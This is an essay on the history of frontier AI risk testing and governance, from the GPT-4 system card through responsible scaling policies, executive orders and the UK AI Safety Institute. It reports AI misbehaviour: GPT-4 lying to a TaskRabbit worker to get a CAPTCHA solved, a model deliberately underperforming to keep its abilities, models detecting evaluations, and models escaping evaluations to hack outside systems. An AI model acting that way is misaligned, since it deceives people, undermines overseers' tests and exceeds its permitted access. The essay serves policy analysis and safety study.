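OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. More than 50 outside experts probed it for risks in the seven months before its release, and the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes their work. They found that the model could save a would-be weapon maker time by finding obscure public information. It was useful for drafting phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, but worse than existing tools at finding new software flaws.

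ARC tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread by itself. Its staff put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. They then asked whether that program, with a cloud server, a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They also tried the model on some of the steps separately:

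- running a phishing attack on a particular person;
- installing an open-source language model on a new server;
- making sensible high-level plans, including spotting the weak points in its own situation;
- hiding its traces on a server;
- hiring people for small jobs through the website TaskRabbit.

The last of these produced the best-known episode. GPT-4 tried to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that keeps out automated users, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A researcher was operating the web browser for GPT-4, so the episode showed the model deceiving someone during a task, but was much weaker evidence that it could do the task alone.

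ARC concluded from these preliminary tests that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating autonomously. But it had worked with several early versions, not the one OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model for the tasks, as someone determined to misuse stolen weights could. When GPT-4 was already on sale, OpenAI acknowledged in the card that ARC would need to test the released version and fine-tune it for the tasks before anyone could reliably judge it.

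### Shevlane and colleagues' framework

Ten weeks later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) turned this kind of exercise into a general scheme. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Christiano. The paper used "extreme risks" to mean harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

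"Model evaluation for extreme risks" distinguished two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do if someone, or the model itself, tried to cause harm. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use its abilities to cause harm. The paper listed nine capabilities to test for: hacking, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, AI development, self-proliferation, and situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of whether it is being trained, tested or used.

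"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under this deliberately pessimistic rule, a model with such capabilities counts as highly dangerous even if it behaves well in an alignment test.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed using test results to decide whether to train a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell others about it, and how tightly to secure it. Testing would begin well before release, on smaller predecessors, and continue at intervals during training, which could be paused if a result was worrying. The paper called for outside researchers and auditors to check the developer's work, and suggested that governments might eventually require audits. It also acknowledged that testers can miss dangers nobody has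 thought of and that a model might behave well because it is being tested.

### The voluntary commitments and what they left out

The White House announced its agreement with the companies on 21 July 2023, eight weeks after that paper appeared. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises:

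1. To red-team their models, with both their own staff and outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and dangers to national security.
2. To share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. To protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and from their own staff.
4. To encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.
5. To help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance through watermarks.
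6. To publish their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
7. To give priority to research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. To build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The July commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new one had to surpass. This excluded every existing product, as did the compute threshold set three months later. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) compared each new model with the company's own best one. Most of these companies were well behind the frontier, and under the July wording they could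 have released models for years without being committed to test any of them.

The harms that the first promise covered can be compared with the earlier papers and with the executive order that followed.

| Harm to test for | GPT-4 system card (March) | Shevlane and colleagues (May) | Commitments (July) | US order (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
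| Copying itself | "Autonomously replicate" | "Self-proliferation" | "Self-replicate" | "Self-replication or propagation" |
| Acting through tools and other systems | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Yes | In its definition of red-teaming |
| Deceiving overseers | In one example | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political strategy, AI development | No | Yes | No | No |

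Self-replication is the entry that best suggests where the July list came from. In early 2023 few people outside a small circle thought of testing a chatbot for it, and ARC had just tested models from two of the seven signatories, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The list as a whole is closer to OpenAI's system card than to the paper. OpenAI may have brought its own headings to the negotiations, though anyone listing fears about chatbots that summer would probably have included most of them.

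The companies promised to look for these dangers but did not commit to any particular response if they found them. The commitments also left out the paper's tests before and during training and its alignment evaluations, and they let each company choose its own outside testers. This fits the view that industry consent determined which proposals were adopted, since the leading signatories promised roughly what they were already doing.

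Vinson & Elkins' *Biden enlists tech titans in AI safety push* quotes Biden calling for "new laws, regulations, and oversight" to follow the companies' voluntary commitments. According to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on much the same subjects took effect. Congress passed no such law, so the commitments remain in effect by their own terms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the signatories on their public disclosures. The average score was slightly above half, and most companies scored zero on protecting model weights, though some may have had protections they reasonably kept private for security.

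The October order made part of the first promise compulsory for developers above its compute threshold. But until NIST issued its guidance, a company that had run no tests had no results to share.

At Bletchley on 2 November, ten countries and the European Union agreed with a group of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, to work together on testing new models before and after release for risks to national security, safety and society. The agreement was a statement by the British chair, with no signatures or penalties, and China was not part of it. It went further than the July commitments by giving governments a role in the testing. A state body such as the new British institute would not be paid by the developer, although it would still depend on the developer for access to the model.

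### What a low score is worth

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failed attempt is ambiguous because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have run the test badly.

Part of this problem is statistical. Suppose that a model has an unknown probability *p* of succeeding at each attempt, and fails all *n* attempts in a test. The highest value of *p* that would still produce such a result 5 percent of the time is given by:

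(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 100 failures, the chance of success per attempt, *p*, could still be about 3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect around 30 successes. More test attempts narrow this uncertainty, but they don't make up for a poor prompt or a missing tool. Someone else may find a better method after release, and the gains Heim and Koessler cited for such techniques suggest how much a test can miss.

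One reply is that testers can work harder than most attackers would. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. ARC did not have fine-tuning access when it tested GPT-4. Developers can also take precautions when test results are uncertain. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could not rule out that the model needed them. Tests sometimes do find a dangerous capability. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

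The weaker point is that testers depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. Nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico (2024) reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* that most of the leading companies had yet to give the British institute a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024, but developers still decide how long testers get. The Financial Times (2025) reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that GPT-4's testers had about six months, while some who tested a successor had less than a week.

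Since then models have also become good at recognising tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. By February 2026 this ability was interfering with actual assessments. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that an early version of the model remarked on being tested so often that the outside evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to draw formal conclusions about the model's alignment.

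A model that can tell when it is being tested undermines alignment evaluations more than capability tests, because it can pass an alignment evaluation by behaving well only while watched. To distort a capability test, it has to fail on purpose. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discovered that a high arithmetic score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities, and its accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. The low score alone would have looked like a real lack of ability. The experiment gave the model an unusually plain reason to fail, so it is weak evidence of how often models do this unprompted.

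Tests can also cause harm. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, ending the duty to share test results, but the voluntary testing agreements survived. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. According to CIO Dive, CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and the government later took the announcement down.

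By then, alarm in Washington over Mythos Preview had again made new AI rules politically possible. Some officials talked about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. An early outline of a new order would have given the government 90 days with a model, but the White House postponed the signing when industry complained of overregulation. The final order allowed 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The change from 90 days to 30 shows the companies' influence on a specific requirement more directly than most documents from 2023 do.

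Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. They can work with officials to choose those partners. The section also specifies that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

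Under the 2026 order, as in the framework of May 2023, a model gets attention because of its measured capability rather than the size of its training run. The definition in Biden's order followed the same logic, but the 2026 order keeps only one of the earlier harms, hacking. Section 3 omits biological weapons, deception and self-replication. The clearest inheritance is institutional. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026) noted that the new process may build on CAISI's evaluations, which began under Biden and also cover biological and chemical weapons.

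A lack of legal authority does not explain why access stayed voluntary. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) observed that regulation would have to come from Congress. That is true of licensing, but Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make developers hand over test results, and no court had ruled that out. Not all the companies resisted compulsion, either. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported that on the day of the signing, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI. That call got no further than Altman's support for licensing had in 2023. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Senator Hawley also wanted compulsory reporting and monitoring, under a bill he had introduced with Senator Richard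 Blumenthal.

The administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August. An official confirmed this to CBS News without describing the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), and the White House did not publish the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected in October that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, act as assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

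### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and, with six companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), concerns terminology. It told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

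The testing measures are in the accord, which calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino describes. First, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the models from unintentionally hacking into systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

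| | Commitments, July 2023 | Order 14110, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Promise | Legal duty to report results | Voluntary | Promise |
| Models | Beyond the frontier of July 2023 | Above 10^26 operations | Above a classified cyber threshold | Frontier models |
| Tester | The company and outsiders it picks | The company | The government | The company, with an outside auditor |
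| After a bad result | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | The company fixes the problem |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed the earlier voluntary commitments in July 2023, and Nvidia had signed that September, so xAI was the only newcomer to the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven signatories, did not sign the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

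The accord nevertheless restores alignment and testing during training, two parts of Shevlane and colleagues' framework that the 2023 commitments had left out. Both were common practice by 2026, so the match is weak evidence of who wrote the text. The layers have a different origin. Banks have long separated the people who take risks from those who check the controls and those who audit the checkers, with the board overseeing them all. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed the same arrangement for AI companies, and Raji and colleagues drew on finance for their internal audit. The drafters could have taken the layers from either, or from any large company's annual report.

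Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Basu also described a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but the accord gives no outsider the power to make a company set one up.

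## Responsible scaling policies

The July 2023 commitments did not specify what a company should do about a bad test result. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's published rule for that case. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, whether through more compute or better methods. The developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and groups them into levels. It chooses tests that should give warning before a model reaches a level and lists the safeguards each level requires. If a model gets close to a level whose safeguards are not ready, the developer promises to stop training it or hold back its release. A company can think more clearly about whether to stop when it does not yet have a finished model and customers waiting.

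### Anthropic's version 1.0

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and dealt only with catastrophes. Anthropic (2023) defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which range from open benches for harmless microbes to sealed suits for Ebola. It acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, which is that people can study Ebola, but nobody had yet built a model above ASL-2. So Anthropic defined only the levels up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

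| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that risks a catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2) | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be much use | Keeps out opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, published test results, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself | Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal them, and states can do so only at significant expense | Leading experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail |

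Anthropic had to have security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, because a thief could undo the model's training to refuse requests. For the same reason, a model counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring out the dangerous ability with extra work costing less than 1 percent of the original training. Anthropic had to meet the conditions for use before anyone, including its own staff, used the model.

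Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra operations. It also aimed to set its tests so that they would give warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. If *T* is the dangerous amount, the worst case is a model that passes a test just below *T*/6 and then grows fourfold before the next one:

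4 × *T*/6 = 2*T*/3

The next test would therefore catch the model while its effective compute was still a third below the danger point, *T*. The buffer works only if capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and the tests trigger at *T*/6. Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer a year later because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

If a test indicated danger, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would resume only when the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

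Anthropic could relax its policy in two ways. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards a global catastrophe, it could loosen the rules after consulting governments. Its board could also amend the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. In a footnote, Anthropic committed not to count other companies' models as part of the background risk when judging how much danger its own model added, because a competitor's dangerous model did not make its own acceptable.

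### Who wrote it

In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, with originating the framework. ARC Evals published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a week later, on 26 September. It credits Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. It asks a developer to specify the limits beyond which scaling is unsafe, the protections it needs, the tests it will run, what it will do if a model passes the limits, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments.

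The safety levels were Anthropic's addition. Amodei told the Bletchley summit that he had devised them himself and written several drafts from scratch (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, and a co-founder spent half of theirs. If those months ran up to publication, the drafting began around June, after Altman's Senate testimony and the statement on extinction. That would be late by Cairney's rule that a solution must exist before the problem gets attention. But the tests already existed, so Anthropic mainly had to attach consequences to their results.

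The idea of a conditional promise to stop was older still. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. This promise depended on a rival's progress, and the charter included no test of OpenAI's own models. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came closer to the RSP in late 2022 and early 2023, when he wrote about standards under which companies would test their systems for danger and hold back those that failed, at first voluntarily and later by law. ARC Evals thanked him, which suggests that some of this reached the RSP through conversation. He was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The policy's inventors, its best-placed advocate and people at Anthropic, the first company to adopt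 it, knew each other well.

### From company policy to government language

Politicians were using the phrase "responsible scaling" before ARC Evals (now METR) published its account of the idea. ARC Evals pointed readers to discussions of it in a California state senator's press release, a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Anthropic's announcement. It also said it had been consulting "several parties". Governments therefore probably got the idea from the same small group that advised Anthropic, at about the same time, rather than from the company.

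That September, Donelan asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The list in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) begins with "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October (Anthropic, *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*). On 27 October, six companies published their policies and the government published its own paper on good practice (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*), 38 days after Anthropic's policy took effect.

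The British paper was voluntary guidance. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six companies' policies with its 42 recommended practices and found that the companies fell short. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared the guidance with Anthropic's policy. Its main recommendation was that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

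The promise to stop became international in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for "intolerable" risk and not develop or deploy a model that exceeded them, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had published a policy. The commitments let each company define intolerable risk for itself, so a company could sign without accepting any limit it expected to reach.

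### The dispute of October 2023

Most people who argued about RSPs that autumn agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that voluntary promises would not be enough. They disagreed about whether such promises would bring stricter rules closer.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano argued that RSPs would make regulation more likely by showing regulators what was practical and making serious precautions seem legitimate. He would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had expected them to make regulation less likely. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, hoped that companies would publish RSPs and governments would turn them into binding law. Developers would then be unable to build models capable of seizing control until researchers understood such models well enough to show they were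 safe. He thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless minority once most of an industry had made a commitment.

Hubinger also considered RSPs a better form of pause. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, so he urged campaigners to write that condition into the policies. He thought companies would give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. His critics replied that a company that decides for itself when to resume faces the same competition that made it scale before. They wanted developers to prove to an outside body that the next model was safe before building it.

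If the choice had been his, Karnofsky would have immediately paused AI development worldwide, including chip production. But he thought that neither the safeguards nor the political support was ready. Campaigning for a pause too early might lead to one in only some countries, or to a ban that covered large training runs but not better chips and algorithms, so that progress would speed up sharply when the ban ended. RSPs offered a compromise, since even people who doubted the danger could agree in advance on what evidence would justify stopping.

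The most detailed criticism came from Simeon Campos, who had spent ten months working on AI standards with risk managers from other industries. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he compared ARC Evals' five components with ISO 31000, the international risk management standard. Under ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and reduces the risks until they fall below that limit. American regulators, for example, require a reactor design to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Anthropic had set no such figure. It conceded in its ASL-3 security standard that a determined state could steal a model, but did not estimate how likely that was or what might follow.

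Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a careful developer carry on if a reckless one is ahead. He thought this exception cancelled the commitment. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state in each one that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

Nobody in 2023 could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly as confidently as a reactor engineer could estimate the chance of a nuclear accident. Campos replied that nuclear engineers had begun in the 1970s with little data on serious accidents and had improved with practice. His stronger argument was that a company can state how much risk it is willing to impose on other people before it can measure that risk, and Anthropic had not done so. Christiano accepted some of the criticism. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but that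 people could reasonably object to calling a 1 percent chance of extinction "responsible". On 26 October, the day after Campos's post, ARC Evals revised its own account of RSPs to make clear that they were no substitute for regulation.

### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes each revision, and the table lists those most relevant to the promise.

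| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Dropped the fixed list of tests and the sixfold buffer. The ability to self-replicate no longer triggered ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
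| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the unconditional promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Added that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases too |

Anthropic's policy changed what the company did while the safeguards were practical to implement. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security requirement to exclude certain insiders, reasoning that the dangers in question did not call for protection against them.

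The next levels would have been far more demanding. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy as version 3.0. First, capability levels were much more ambiguous than expected. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic couldn't rule out that they were dangerous, but the results didn't prove that they were. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND had judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 in a way that was easy to meet, but thought that would go against the policy's intent.

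Under the new rules, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make that argument but Anthropic cannot yet. If a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The company argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, which is nearly the same reasoning that the 2023 footnote had ruled out.

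Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Campos had therefore identified the weakness but was wrong about the mechanism, because the company never used its emergency exception and instead rewrote the policy before the promise became hard to keep. The critics who expected competition to weaken a voluntary commitment to pause were closer to right. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

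Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. The board always had the power to amend the policy. But the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepted that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reply described more than a dozen occasions when employees had presented the RSP as binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

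In one respect, Version 3.0 moves towards what Campos wanted. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and outside experts must review some of these reports. The policy still sets no numerical limit. A better policy at one company also doesn't solve the problem of competition. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argued that such policies control releases within a company well but do little to coordinate companies. It proposed a public registry where developers and agencies would file their planned responses to particular emergencies.

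On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it, and that the company might extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors regard a short pause as ruinous. Security was also the main thing that version 1.0 required before training, but this delay is voluntary and Anthropic can end it when it likes. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as the current policy.

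### The laws in California and New York

Christiano's prediction that RSPs would lead to regulation has partly come true. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, written by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had been talking about responsible scaling two years earlier. Its main duties apply to developers above the 10^26 threshold with annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any significant change. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

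Anthropic says that RSPs helped to inform both laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, but Wiener's early use of the phrase supports the claim, and the frameworks the laws require resemble those the companies had already published.

Neither law includes the promise to stop, though legislators in both states had tried to add something like it. An earlier Wiener bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but Hochul and the legislature removed it from the final law. Hubinger had expected governments to make the stopping rule compulsory once companies had adopted it voluntarily. The states instead required companies to publish safety frameworks and let each company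 choose its own thresholds. This fits the view that industry consent decides what passes, since the largest developers already published such frameworks and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53.

The laws do not make Anthropic's RSP binding. The company meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and still describes the RSP as voluntary. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe more broadly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the current RSP focuses on threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems.

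In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to go further. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit the speed of development. One of the limits is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Amodei also argues that the federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A compulsory wait would put a small part of the 2023 promise into law and bind Anthropic's competitors as well.

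## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

In 2023 the British government began building a team to test AI developers' models on the public's behalf. Under a responsible scaling policy, by contrast, the developer tests its own models or picks the outsiders who do. The team started that spring as the Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks). It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit. Several other governments soon set up similar bodies. Ministers had first announced the taskforce for a different purpose, to help Britain build and use its own AI.

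### From national capability to testing for risk

In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers, urged ministers to build "national capability" in foundation models. Its follow-up briefing in April, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), set out seven things this capability should do. One was to provide a "proving ground" where experts could test what models can and cannot do. Most of the others concerned growth, adoption, research and access to the technology.

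The UK government announced the taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and security strategy. The taskforce was to advance "UK sovereign capability in foundation models" and to advise ministers. The announcement did not mention testing models for danger.

The UK government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April. According to its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The plan already included safety, mostly as a way to make businesses and the public trust the technology enough to use it.

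By 18 June the priorities had changed. That day the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. In April he had written an essay for the Financial Times urging governments to slow the race to "God-like AI". The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. The change therefore happened in the eight weeks after 24 April, which also included Altman's Senate testimony, the one-sentence statement on extinction, and a meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The documents don't show who argued for the change.

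The taskforce was renamed on 7 September. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement made twelve days later, said the new name explicitly acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk. It still listed strengthening British AI and finding uses for AI in the public sector among the taskforce's tasks. A House of Lords committee had asked Hogarth that month whether he was neglecting the opportunities. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he called it "a sequencing challenge" and said he had put national security risks first.

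The taskforce never got to the second part of the sequence. When it became the institute in November, the technology department kept the work on public services and national capability, according to Markson (2023), *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. National capability now has a separate programme, Sovereign AI. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes the competition that the programme is running for British start-ups. The taskforce's original budget was also £100 million.

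### Staff, models and powers

When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured its progress by its team's combined years of experience, and its first report, in September, gave a total of more than 50. A few days later, Hogarth told the Lords committee that he had ten frontier AI researchers, an average of about five years each. The second report, on 30 October, gave a total of 150 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

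Growth then slowed, and the AI Safety Institute reported 168 years of combined experience in January 2024, after two senior researchers had left. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and plans for an office in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Years of experience show how senior a team is but not whether it has tested anything. They do reflect hiring, which Hogarth considered his hardest problem. He told the Lords that companies were offering researchers ten times a government salary to stay.

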